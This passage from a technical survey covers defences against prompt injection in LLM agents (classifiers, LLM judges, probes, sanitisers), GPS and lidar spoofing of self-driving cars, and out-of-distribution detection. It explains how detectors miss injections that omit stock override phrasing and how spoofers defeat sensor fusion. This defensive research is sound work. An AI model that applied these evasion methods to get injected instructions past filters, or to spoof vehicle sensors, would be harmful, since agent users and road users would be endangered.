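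Software can remove hidden markup by keeping only the text that a browser would display. Invisible characters need more care, because some join emoji or control how letters connect in Persian and several Indian scripts. Lookalike letters are harder still, because the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look identical but have different codes. A filter searching for an English word will miss it if one letter is Cyrillic. Unicode's standard normalisation forms don't merge the two, since they are different letters. The software needs a separate table of easily confused characters, and should apply it only to words that mix alphabets, or it will corrupt ordinary Russian.

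Small detectors are especially vulnerable to odd spellings. A language model may still understand a word with a hyphen in the middle, but a classifier trained on normal spelling may not recognise it. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *CommandSans*, found this weakness when they invited people to attack their filter. They retrained it on examples with random characters and HTML tags inserted, and the new version stopped every variant of the attack that had previously worked. Meta instead changed how its detector splits text into tokens.

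An attacker can also imitate the formatting that an agent's software uses to mark who is speaking. *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules, without calling a model, to remove forged headings and conversation turns. It treats only the user's first message as trusted, so a forged user turn gains no authority even if the rules miss it.

Normalisation can destroy evidence too. Unicode can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a combining accent, and normalisation converts both to the same form. If the program in the example crashes because it treats the two as different file names, the normalised report no longer shows the cause. The project should keep the original for the tools that reproduce the crash and give the model the normalised copy.

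In the example, this stage deletes the comment and the invisible characters. It leaves the request at the end of the error log but changes it to ordinary spelling.

### Small trained classifiers

A detector usually returns a score, and the software flags any text whose score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags.

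Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, estimates the probability that a piece of text is an attack. It comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Chennabasappa and colleagues trained it on harmless web pages, user prompts and ordinary instructions, together with known attacks, synthetic attacks and attacks that testers had used against earlier versions. Its predecessor was meant to detect any attempt to divert an agent, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to detect only explicit techniques, such as telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions.

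Meta tested both models on a private, fixed dataset drawn from different sources than the training data. With the threshold set for 1% false positives on English text, the larger model detected 97.5% of attacks and the smaller one 88.7%. On an A100 graphics processor, the larger model took 92.4 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens and the smaller one took 19.3.

The predecessor caught only 21.2% of attacks at the same false-positive rate, although its AUC was slightly higher (0.987, against 0.98 for the new 86-million-parameter model). AUC, a common overall measure, is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless text. It covers every possible threshold, including many that no one would use because they block too much. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore separates how well a detector ranks texts from how well it classifies them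 at a low false-positive rate.

Meta's private collection contains direct attacks, in which the attacker writes to the model. Results are weaker for indirect prompt injection. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, has 97 tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel, with fixed attacks planted in the tool results. When Meta replayed recorded AgentDojo runs, the larger model reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5% with almost no loss of completed tasks. *LlamaFirewall* cautions that these recordings cover a narrow class of attack.

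Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the larger Prompt Guard 2 on a different benchmark, InjecAgent, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. The detector's effectiveness depended heavily on the attack's wording. When the planted text told the agent to ignore all previous instructions, the detector reduced the attack success rate from 38.6% to 0.1%. When the same instruction appeared without that phrase, the rate fell only from 34.4% to 33.8%. The request in the example log has no such phrase, so Prompt Guard 2 would probably let it through.

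*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested both model sizes on other fixed sets of indirect attacks, using a threshold chosen beforehand. The larger model missed 13 of 60 harmful instructions and 104 of 150 attempts to divert the task, and it flagged 14.5% of harmless texts. The smaller model flagged only 2.7% of harmless texts but missed 54 of the harmful instructions and 145 of the diversion attempts. These sets are small, but there were too many misses to attribute to chance.

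The way researchers test detectors may be part of the problem. According to *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), common test collections don't resemble the structured tool output that an agent receives, and nobody checks whether they overlap with a detector's training data. On real tool output, the detectors it examined raised false alarms on a fifth of harmless items at their default thresholds. With thresholds raised to bring false alarms down to 1%, they missed almost every injected output. At that same rate, PIGuard, one of those detectors, caught nearly every attack on BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and similar documents.

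### A second language model as detector

A larger model can compare the text with the user's task, which a small classifier usually can't. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this without any training by asking an ordinary language model whether a tool result contains an injected prompt. If it does, the model must also copy out the injected text. The copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the software searches for the same words in the same order, with any characters between them, and deletes the match.

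Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo with four fixed styles of attack and 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. With GPT-4.1 as the detector, it flagged 0.56% of harmless tool results and missed 0.13% of attacks. At least one of the four styles succeeded in 54.5% of cases without a defence, and in none with PromptArmor. They also looked for signs that GPT-4.1 had memorised the benchmark, and found that its continuations closely matched only 3.5% of the test items.

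Accuracy depends heavily on the detector model. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of attacks. Adding a definition of prompt injection to its instructions reduced that to 16% but raised its false positives from almost none to 11%. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, flagged 63% of harmless inputs when it answered directly and missed 76% of attacks when it reasoned first. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made almost no errors either way.

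Large detectors are slower, though Shi and colleagues don't report PromptArmor's delay. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026), which compares several detectors, measured delays of less than a millisecond for a rule-based scanner and of seconds for a language model acting as judge. It also found attacks that only the lighter detectors caught. It proposes predicting which detectors each input needs, so that the language model doesn't have to read every input.

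DataSentinel instead uses a language model trained to be unusually easy to divert. The software prompts the model to repeat a secret string while reading the suspect text, and treats a failure as evidence that the text contains an instruction. This avoids having to define what an attack looks like, but results on AgentDojo have been poor and inconsistent. Shi and colleagues measured a false positive rate of only 0.10%, but the detector missed 48.8% of attacks. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that its false alarms cut the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 81.4% to 36.6%. A false positive rate of 0.10% could hardly cause such a large drop, so the two teams probably ran the detector under different settings.

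A capable second model has a good chance of catching the request in the example log, because there is no obvious reason for an error log to mention a label and nobody asked the agent to add one.

### Signals from inside the model

A third kind of detector uses a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text, rather than the text itself. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers to predict whether the model has just processed an injected instruction. The probe adds little computation because the model has already produced the numbers. However, the developer needs access to the model's internals, and the warning comes after the model has processed the text, though before it acts.

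*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses a probe's warning to change the model's next response. When the probe fires, the software starts that response with a passage of reasoning, which the model then continues. A false alarm adds some text but doesn't block the task.

A probe can score very well without detecting injected instructions. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested probes on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can operate a computer from screenshots. The researchers planted instructions in a visible banner, in the text description of the screen or in a tool result, with 15 combinations of wording and position for each. At every step, the probe used 107,520 numbers to estimate whether an injection was present, but the test set had only 20 runs. With so many numbers and so few runs, a classifier can easily find a difference unrelated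 to the instructions, such as the presence of a banner. The paper gives this as the most plausible explanation for the results on the banner attacks.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found a related fault in the usual training method. Researchers take harmless examples from other moments in the same attacked runs, so a probe can learn features of the conversation as well as signs of the attack. It then raises false alarms on harmless content that shares those features. If the probe is a first filter, each false alarm requires a slower second check. The paper's remedy, changing the training examples, also improves classifiers that read only the text.

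### Rewriting the text

A detector that blocks a whole document also blocks its useful content. Das and colleagues tested one such detector on AgentDojo. It stopped every attack on GPT-4o but reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 69% to 7%. A sanitiser tries to remove only the malicious instructions. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) describes one that deletes individual sentences, with the aims of safety and utility.

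The simplest sanitiser is a language model with suitable instructions. *No More, No Less* (2026) reproduces a prompt that gives the model the user's task and a tool result, and asks for a cleaned version of the result in the same format. The model must also return a brief explanation and a true-or-false verdict, which the software can log.

DataFilter trains a model for this job. Wang, Chen and colleagues started with 19,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and accompanying data. They kept a harmless copy of each example and made three more in which they inserted an instruction from elsewhere in the collection, each time with a different style of attack. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, to reproduce the data without the insertion. For a trusted instruction $u$, suspect data $x$ and the correct clean text $x_{\text{clean}}$,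 training reduces

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(x_{\text{clean}} \mid u, x)$$

This quantity is small when the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives the clean text a high probability. When an attack came at the end of the text, early versions deleted it but then invented a new ending, so the researchers added examples in which the correct output stops abruptly.

The filter needs the user's instruction as well as the data. For example, an email titled "TODOs for the week" contains commands that the filter should keep if the user has asked about them. When the researchers trained a version without the user's instruction, it stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but it did so by deleting almost anything that looked like a command, including harmless text. For JSON, the software filters each field separately and reassembles the result, because filtering the whole file could make it unreadable.

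Wang, Chen and colleagues compared DataFilter with three of the detectors above. All the tests used GPT-4o as the agent's model and fixed attacks. The AgentDojo attack in the table is worded as an important message.

| Defence | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Successful attacks, InjecAgent, plain wording | Successful attacks, InjecAgent, with "ignore" phrase | Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed |
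|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 34.4% | 38.6% | 81.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 25.9% | 33.8% | 0.1% | 71.1% |
| DataSentinel | 36.7% | 34.8% | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| PromptArmor (GPT-4.1) | 2.5% | 11.2% | 10.0% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 79.4% |

This comparison comes from the DataFilter paper itself, which used a rebuilt version of PromptArmor with a modified prompt because PromptArmor's code wasn't public. The paper reports completed tasks instead of a false-positive rate, which is reasonable for a sanitiser, since deleting one harmless sentence may not affect the task. It estimates from the published speeds of commercial services that DataFilter adds 0.5 to 0.6 seconds to each task. Attackers who can adapt to the filter succeed far more often than the comparison suggests, with a success rate of 83% in the paper's hardest test.

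CommandSans deletes individual tokens that a classifier marks as addressed to an AI system. To train the classifier, which has 279 million parameters, Das and colleagues had GPT-4 mark such passages in 4,000 examples of tool use and ordinary instructions, leaving instructions to people unmarked. The classifier can't follow instructions itself, so it is harder to attack by the same route as the agent. They trained a second version on the same examples plus 5,431 synthetic tool results containing attacks.

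With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the first version reduced successful attacks from 34.7% to 5.8%, and the second to 3.5%. The agent completed slightly more harmless tasks with either version than with no filter. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, the first version lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 79% to 68%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the filter doesn't make the agent less useful. The extra attack examples had mixed effects. On BIPIA, successful attacks fell from 57.1% to 13.8% with the first version, but only to 26.5% with the second. All of these tests used fixed attacks.

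The first version hardly helped with BIPIA's questions about code (35.5% before, 35.0% after). It removed the malicious instructions but left the malicious code beside them. A maintenance agent would have the same problem with a harmful patch, which needs no instruction if the agent is going to run it anyway. *PARSE* (2026) hypothesises, but does not test, that a general sanitiser might also remove too much from legal and financial documents by mistaking words such as "shall" for commands.

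*MINE* (2026) reverses the task by keeping only the evidence relevant to the user's question. This also shortens the model's input and output. Under one attack designed to provoke long answers, two competing defences took two to three times as long as usual, while *MINE* did not slow down. However, this approach could remove a detail from a bug report that looks irrelevant but explains the crash.

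Rewriting can also create an attack. A filter in Internet Explorer 8 activated previously harmless code by altering suspicious parts of web pages. Similarly, a text sanitiser could delete the middle of a passage and join the two ends into a new instruction, so the software should run the detector again on the rewritten text.

In the example, either sanitiser should delete the request for an approval label and keep the version number, the error log and the three steps. The steps are also instructions, but CommandSans would keep them because the stranger addressed them to the maintainers, and DataFilter would keep them because they serve the maintainer's request. If the stranger had hidden a harmful command among the steps, both sanitisers could keep it for the same reasons.

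## Checking sensor readings against prediction and against other sensors

A position fix is easier to check than a bug report, which can contain almost any claim and gives a text filter little to compare it with. A car travelling at 20 metres per second will be about 20 metres further on after one second, so a fix that puts it 200 metres away is wrong, whether a fault, a reflection or an attacker caused it. The car's other sensors provide another check. If the satellite receiver reports a sharp left turn, the inertial sensors should have registered the rotation.

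The check doesn't depend on who sent the signal, so it is useful where nobody can verify the sender. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) explains that civilian GPS signals carry no authentication, so an attacker can spoof a receiver by sending it stronger counterfeit signals that control the position it reports. The paper cites an investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events in Russia since 2016, affecting the systems of 1,311 civilian vessels.

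### Predicting a reading and testing it

Engineers usually combine readings from position sensors using a Kalman filter, a program that keeps a running estimate of the vehicle's position, speed and orientation and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. Shen and colleagues counted 18 papers on combining position sensors at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, and 14 of them used a Kalman filter.

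The filter alternates between two steps. In the prediction step, it updates its last estimate with the movement recorded by the inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses acceleration and rotation. The uncertainty grows during this step because small errors add up. In the update step, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards a position from another sensor. The more uncertain the estimate is compared with the new reading, the further the filter moves it. The other sensor may be the satellite receiver or a lidar locator, which measures distances by timing laser pulses and matches the resulting cloud of points to a stored map.

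Let $x$ be the predicted state and $P$ its covariance, the matrix that expresses its uncertainty. Let $z$ be the new measurement and $R$ the covariance of its errors. The matrix $H$ converts a state into the reading a sensor should give in that state. The filter computes

$$\nu = z - Hx, \qquad S = HPH^T + R, \qquad K = PH^TS^{-1}, \qquad \hat{x} = x + K\nu$$

The innovation $\nu$ is the measurement minus the prediction, and $S$ describes how large an innovation the filter should expect. $K$ is the gain, which sets how far the estimate moves. Before the update, most filters apply a gate, which is an admission rule based on the innovation's size relative to $S$:

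$$d^2 = \nu^T S^{-1} \nu$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution and the covariances are right, $d^2$ has a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the measurement has components. For a two-dimensional position, 99% of true readings give a $d^2$ below 9.21.

Suppose the first coordinate runs along the road and the second across it, both in metres, and $S = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$. Under the filter's model, a typical discrepancy is then two metres along the road and one metre across it.

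| Innovation | Calculation | $d^2$ | Result at 9.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 9/4 + 1/1 | 3.25 | Accepted |
| (5, 2) | 25/4 + 4/1 | 10.25 | Refused |
| (1, 3) | 1/4 + 9/1 | 9.25 | Refused |

The readings in the top and bottom rows are equally far from the prediction, but the gate rejects the bottom one because most of its discrepancy is across the road, where the expected error is smaller than along it.

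A false reading still changes the estimate if it is accepted. If the prediction and the receiver contribute equally to $S$, the gain is one half, and the reading in the top row moves the estimate 1.5 metres along the road and 0.5 metres across it.

At this threshold, the gate also rejects 1% of valid readings. With one satellite fix per second, it rejects a valid fix about every 100 seconds, which does little harm if the next fix is accepted. Some filters give an outlier less weight instead of discarding it. How strict the gate should be depends on how much harm is done by rejecting a valid reading and by accepting a faulty one.

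The gate also widens as the filter's uncertainty grows. After a long tunnel, $S$ might have grown to $\mathrm{diag}(16, 4)$, and the reading (5, 2) would then score only 2.56 and pass. The gate has to widen because the estimate may be several metres out, and a good fix would correct it. But a false fix equally far from the estimate would pass too. And because the gate compares each reading with the filter's estimate, it may reject a correct reading if that estimate is already badly wrong.

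### False readings that agree with one another

Comparing sensors with each other has a limit that Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. A grid's control centre uses $m$ meter readings to estimate $n$ quantities, such as the voltage angles at different points. In the simplified linear model that engineers often use, the readings are

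$$z = Hx + e$$

where $x$ holds the true quantities and $e$ the meters' errors. With a matrix $W$ that gives more weight to more accurate meters, the estimate that fits the readings best is

$$\hat{x} = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TWz$$

The centre then computes the residual $z - H\hat{x}$, the part of the readings that the estimate doesn't explain. If the residual's length exceeds a threshold, the centre concludes that some readings are bad.

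Now suppose an attacker adds $a = Hc$ to the readings, for any vector $c$ the attacker likes. The new estimate is

$$\hat{x}_{\text{bad}} = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TW(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The estimate has moved by $c$ and the residual hasn't changed. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large $c$ is.

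Comparing sensors with each other can miss an attack that shifts all their readings by the same amount. Suppose two equally accurate sensors measure the same position and read 10.1 and 9.9 metres. The estimate is their average, 10, and the residuals (each reading minus the estimate) are 0.1 and −0.1. If an attacker adds five metres to both readings, the estimate becomes 15 and the residuals stay the same. If the attacker can change only the first sensor, the readings are 15.1 and 9.9, the estimate is 12.5, and the residuals grow to 2.6 and −2.6, which a sensible threshold would catch.

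The attacker therefore has to know $H$, which depends on the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines, and control enough meters to make the changes agree. Any $m - n + 1$ meters are enough for some undetectable attack, though an attacker who can choose the meters may need far fewer. In a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that ten were enough in most cases to introduce a chosen error into one quantity. They worked in simulation and acknowledge that power companies usually keep the configuration secret and protect their meters.

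The proof concerns readings taken at a single moment. A vehicle's filter also has its prediction, so if every position sensor's reading suddenly shifted by five metres, the innovation would show it. A gradual shift is harder to detect, because each accepted reading moves the next prediction slightly in the same direction.

### When the gate refuses the correct sensor

An attacker who spoofs only the satellite signals leaves the lidar unaffected, so the positions from the two sensors should differ. Many researchers therefore expected that combining the sensors would defeat satellite spoofing. Shen and colleagues tested this in 2020 on the filter from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. The filter combines satellite, lidar and inertial data, and Baidu had measured its accuracy at 5.4 centimetres on real roads.

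The researchers first searched for the false satellite fixes that would move the position estimate furthest sideways in ten seconds. On a synthetic drive with no sensor noise, the fixes never moved the estimate more than 7.6 centimetres. The gate limited the effect of each false fix, and the lidar locator sent five corrections before the next false fix arrived. On a recorded drive in California, the error stayed below the 0.895 metres needed to leave a local road in 76% of the ten-second windows. But in 14% of the windows, the error grew exponentially and exceeded two metres.

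These failures happened when the filter's estimate was uncertain and the lidar locator was reporting high uncertainty. The filter then gave the false fixes more weight. Its estimate moved so far that the correct lidar positions failed the gate, leaving nothing to offset the false fixes. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

Their attack, FusionRipper, exploits periods when the filter is uncertain. The attacker follows the car but can't observe the filter's uncertainty, so they start with a small constant offset. If the car drifts noticeably in its lane, the filter is probably uncertain, and the attacker increases the offset quickly. With two minutes and the best settings for each of six recorded drives, the attack shifted the position estimate far enough to send the car off the road from at least 97% of starting points and into the oncoming lane from at least 91.3%. When the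 researchers chose the settings beforehand from other drives, the average success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. On the Californian drive, a constant offset alone succeeded in only 14.1% of off-road attempts.

Shen and colleagues altered recorded data and did not transmit false signals to a real car. In a simulator running the complete Apollo system, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. They couldn't test other companies' production filters because none were public. They had no map for the lidar locator on five of the six drives, so they assumed it always gave the true position, which made the attack harder.

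Later work has made these attacks faster. Shen and colleagues found no significant link between inertial measurements and take-over. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues challenged that in *The Ghost Navigator* (2025), finding that the filter gives satellite fixes more weight as acceleration increases. They timed attacks to periods of acceleration or steady cruising and compared them with FusionRipper on Baidu data, with errors added to imitate real conditions. Their method succeeded in 82.0% of off-road attempts and 73.5% of wrong-way attempts, against 59.5% and 45.5% for FusionRipper. Shen and colleagues had measured 84.3% and 74.2% for FusionRipper with position errors three times the normal size, so differences between the tests probably explain part of the gap.

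Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack on a real vehicle moving at only one to four metres per second, and it struck the kerb. For legal reasons, they fed the vehicle simulated false fixes instead of transmitting them. In the same year, *Anomaly Detection and Secure Position Estimation* (Liu and Wang, 2025) described another attack that passes the chi-square test and drives a car off the road.

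A device may also ignore a disagreement between its sensors. Smartphones combine satellite positions with those from Wi-Fi and mobile networks. In tests reported in *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025), the network position contradicted the spoofed satellite position, but the phone still gave apps a combined position close to the false one. The false signals imitated a favourable arrangement of satellites, so the satellite position looked precise and the phone gave it the most weight.

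### Spoofed lidar

Attackers can also spoof lidar by sending laser pulses that its receiver mistakes for reflections. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), false pulses caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in all three lidar positioning algorithms tested on ground vehicles.

Earlier attacks of this kind worked mainly in places with few distinctive features. The software estimates movement by finding the shift that best lines up one scan with the next, and in a street full of walls and corners the genuine points keep that estimate close to correct. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame this by arranging false points into surfaces that all pull the estimate in the same direction and moving those surfaces between scans. The software ignores pairs of points that are too far apart, but each movement was just small enough to stay within that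 limit.

In simulated attacks on recorded urban drives, 87.2% of attempts caused an error of at least three metres, compared with 22.8% for an older method that used a stationary false wall. With a real lidar indoors, the attack succeeded close to 100% of the time against all three algorithms tested. The attacker must know the lidar's scan pattern.

Nagata and colleagues also built a defence that compares the lidar's estimate of speed and direction with an inertial one. It combines the two discrepancies into a score:

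$$D = w_{\text{ori}}E_{\text{orientation}} + w_{\text{speed}}E_{\text{speed}}$$

If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the vehicle discards the lidar position and navigates from its inertial sensors until the attack ends. It then restarts the lidar software and joins the new path to the old one. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the detector caught 97% of the errors caused by spoofing. These tests used the original attack, not a version adjusted to keep $D$ low. The weights are also hard to set for a route the developers don't know in advance, and inertial navigation becomes less accurate the longer it runs alone.

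An attacker can jam a lidar by sending pulses at a much higher rate than the lidar does, which makes the scan almost random. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026), the false points in the resulting scan are statistically indistinguishable from the real ones. The paper instead uses the full waveform, the complete record of light reaching the receiver, which contains information missing from the list of points. Most commercial lidars don't make this record available, so carmakers can't add the defence through a software update alone.

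An attack may not need a transmitter. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) showed in *Seeing is Deceiving* that mirror-like surfaces can make objects appear in a lidar scan or disappear from it. In their tests on Autoware, an open-source driving system, these surfaces disrupted object detection and caused hazardous driving.

Whether a false scan leads to a crash depends on the rest of the vehicle. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces each attack to the resulting driving error. Hiding an object from lidar leads to a collision only if the lidar dominates the combined result, the attack is nearly continuous and the hidden object is close. A camera that also detects the object can prevent the collision if the software gives it enough weight.

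### Independent sensors

To catch a false position, a car needs another source that the attacker hasn't influenced, which a camera can provide. In the FusionRipper attack, the position estimate places the car in the middle of its lane while a camera would show it crossing the line. When Shen and colleagues examined Apollo, it didn't use its lane detector to check the position estimate.

*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) turned the idea into a defence that detects attacks that shift the car's estimated position sideways, then stops the car in its current lane. Its tests covered recorded drives, simulation and physical driving. The defence withstood an idealised attack designed to avoid detection and another aimed at the lane detector while the car was stopping. But lane markings look much the same along a road, so they can't be used to detect a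 forward or backward shift in the estimate.

Shen and colleagues point out other difficulties. Cars leave their lanes for legitimate reasons, lane markings wear away, and attackers can fool lane detectors too. Even a perfect alarm leaves the car without a reliable position, so the car may be unable to find the hard shoulder, and stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. An attacker who only wants to disable the car could therefore succeed by triggering the alarm.

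Inertial sensors receive no outside signals, so false satellite signals don't affect them. But an attacker may be able to predict their readings. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) considers a device attached to a drone or other unmanned vehicle. The device's own inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures the same motion as the vehicle's, so the attacker can make the false position track agree with the vehicle's inertial data.

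*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) identifies a similar gap in numerical checks of GNSS (satellite positioning systems such as GPS). If a false route matches both the car's actual motion and the road network, the numbers may all agree. The paper uses a model that interprets images and text together. This adds information from the surroundings, but the result depends on how well the model handles scenes unlike its training data.

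### Evidence gathered over time

A gate that tests one reading at a time misses small errors that always point the same way. Suppose a sensor's errors have a standard deviation of one metre and an attacker shifts every reading by half a metre. A single reading barely reveals the shift. But if the errors are independent, the average of $N$ readings has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$ metres. With 100 readings, that is 0.1 metres, so the half-metre shift is five standard deviations.

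The test needs a reference that the false fixes don't affect. The filter's own prediction is a poor choice, because it gradually follows the false position and the innovations shrink. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, instead compare the distance between satellite fixes with the distance implied by the vehicle's motion sensors. If $\Delta p_k$ is the movement in each case, the quantity of interest is

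$$r_k = \Delta p_k^{\text{GNSS}} - \Delta p_k^{\text{motion}}$$

A neural network analyzes how this difference changes over a window of time to determine whether spoofing is under way at the end of that window. It uses only present and past data, as a detector in a moving car must.

A longer window can reveal a slower drift, but the car travels further before the alarm. The motion sensors' errors also build up and eventually hide the drift. Zhang and colleagues warn that watching the filter's internal state may have limited effect against small disturbances that accumulate gradually.

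The receiver can provide more evidence from the signal itself, such as its strength relative to noise and whether its frequency shift fits the satellite's motion. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) tested such features on real spoofing data, with about 158,000 observations from an aerial vehicle and 69,000 from ground vehicles. These features helped separate false signals from genuine ones, but the stealthier the attack, the more its signals resembled normal ones.

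### Authenticated signals and active challenges

Satellites could also sign their signals, much as a webhook's sender signs a message, so that an attacker without the key could not forge one. In 2020, Shen and colleagues judged that adding signatures to civilian GPS would require major changes to satellites and receivers. Signatures would also not stop an attacker from replaying a recorded signal. A webhook receiver can refuse an old message by checking its timestamp, but a satellite receiver calculates distance from the signal's arrival time. A recording that arrives a microsecond late still has a valid signature and adds about 300 metres to the apparent distance from the satellite.

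Receivers with several antennas can detect simple spoofing by comparing the directions signals arrive from. Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, whereas a simple spoofer sends all its signals from one place. Shen and colleagues caution that more advanced spoofers can get around some checks of this kind.

Unlike a satellite receiver, lidar emits its own signal, so it can check returns against what it sent. If it randomly varies the timing of its pulses, or gives each one a recognisable pattern, it can reject returns that don't match. An attacker who sends pulses on a fixed schedule no longer knows where the false points will appear. Nagata and colleagues call this a promising defence and expect their own attack to be less effective against lidars that have it. They suggest that future attacks might relay the lidar's pulses to avoid having to predict the timing. *Neural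 Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* reports that existing countermeasures against jamming still allow serious failures, including undetected pedestrians.

A mirror passes the challenge because it returns the lidar's own pulses with the correct timing and pattern. The software has to look for false points in the scan instead, as *MirrorGuard* (2026) does when it removes the phantom returns a mirror creates.

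## Rejecting inputs that a perception model was not trained to handle

A camera frame can pass every physical check and still show something a car's software can't recognise. Suppose a model has been trained to sort road users into cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and a horse-drawn cart appears. The camera works and the lidar also detects the cart, but the model has no class for carts, so it picks one of its three. The model's measured accuracy doesn't apply to carts, because its developers tested it on only those three classes.

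Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) note in *One Model, Many Behaviors* that modern models often give confident wrong answers to inputs unlike their training data. Many researchers therefore want models to check for such inputs and decline them. This check compares an input with the model's training data, whereas a position gate compares a reading with the vehicle's predicted motion.

Researchers call the unfamiliar input out-of-distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, define the term for whole distributions. A distribution is out-of-distribution relative to a reference if, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a region $D$ with

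$$P_{\text{new}}(D) > \delta \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{ref}}(D) < \epsilon \ \text{ for every } \epsilon > 0$$

New inputs are out-of-distribution when almost all of them fall where the reference distribution has no probability. Photographs of cars are out-of-distribution for an animal classifier, but a blurred photograph of a dog is not, even if all the training photographs were sharp, because "dog" is still the right answer. The distinction matters for a self-driving vehicle, which can't reject every frame taken in rain. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that all the methods they tested had serious trouble when the familiar images included blurred, restyled or otherwise altered ones.

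To turn the idea into an admission rule, a developer needs a score $S(x)$ that is higher for familiar inputs and a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{accept } x \ \text{ if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \qquad \text{otherwise refuse}$$

The developer can set the threshold $\lambda$ using only familiar inputs, which is convenient because nobody can collect examples of everything unexpected. With 10,000 familiar images held back from training, placing $\lambda$ just above the 500th lowest score lets 95% of them through. The developer therefore chooses the rate of false refusals but has to measure the rate of false acceptances by testing.

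### Three scores

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If $f_i(x)$ is the logit for class $i$ out of $K$, the simplest score is the highest probability:

$$S_{\text{prob}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed using a classifier's highest class probability as a starting point for comparing ways to detect unfamiliar inputs, but warned that this probability alone is a misleading guide to confidence. One reason is that the class probabilities always add up to one, even when the image matches no class well.

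The energy score keeps the information that this step discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a constant, usually 1. Training lowers the energy of the training examples, so the rule accepts an input if $-E(x)$ exceeds the threshold. With $T = 1$, the two scores are related by

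$$\log S_{\text{prob}}(x) = E(x) + \max_i f_i(x)$$

Computing the probability therefore cancels the overall level of the logits. Three invented inputs to the road-user model show the effect:

| Logits (car, cyclist, pedestrian) | Highest probability | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 0) | 0.993 | 10.01 |
| (5, 0, −5) | 0.993 | 5.01 |
| (10, 10, 0) | 0.500 | 10.69 |

The middle input matches every class less well than the top one, which changes its energy but not its class probabilities. The bottom input could be a person climbing onto a bicycle in front of a car. It strongly matches two classes, so a threshold on probability might reject it, while a threshold on energy would accept it.

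Liu, Owens and colleagues give a real example of the same pattern, using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A familiar image and an unfamiliar one had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of top probability reduced the average share wrongly accepted from 51.0% to 33.0%.

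The third approach looks at the features, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its logits. Images of the same class tend to form a cluster in this space. If $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector of $x$, $\mu_c$ the average vector for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix estimated from the training data, the Mahalanobis score is

$$S_{\text{dist}}(x) = -\min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^T\, \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

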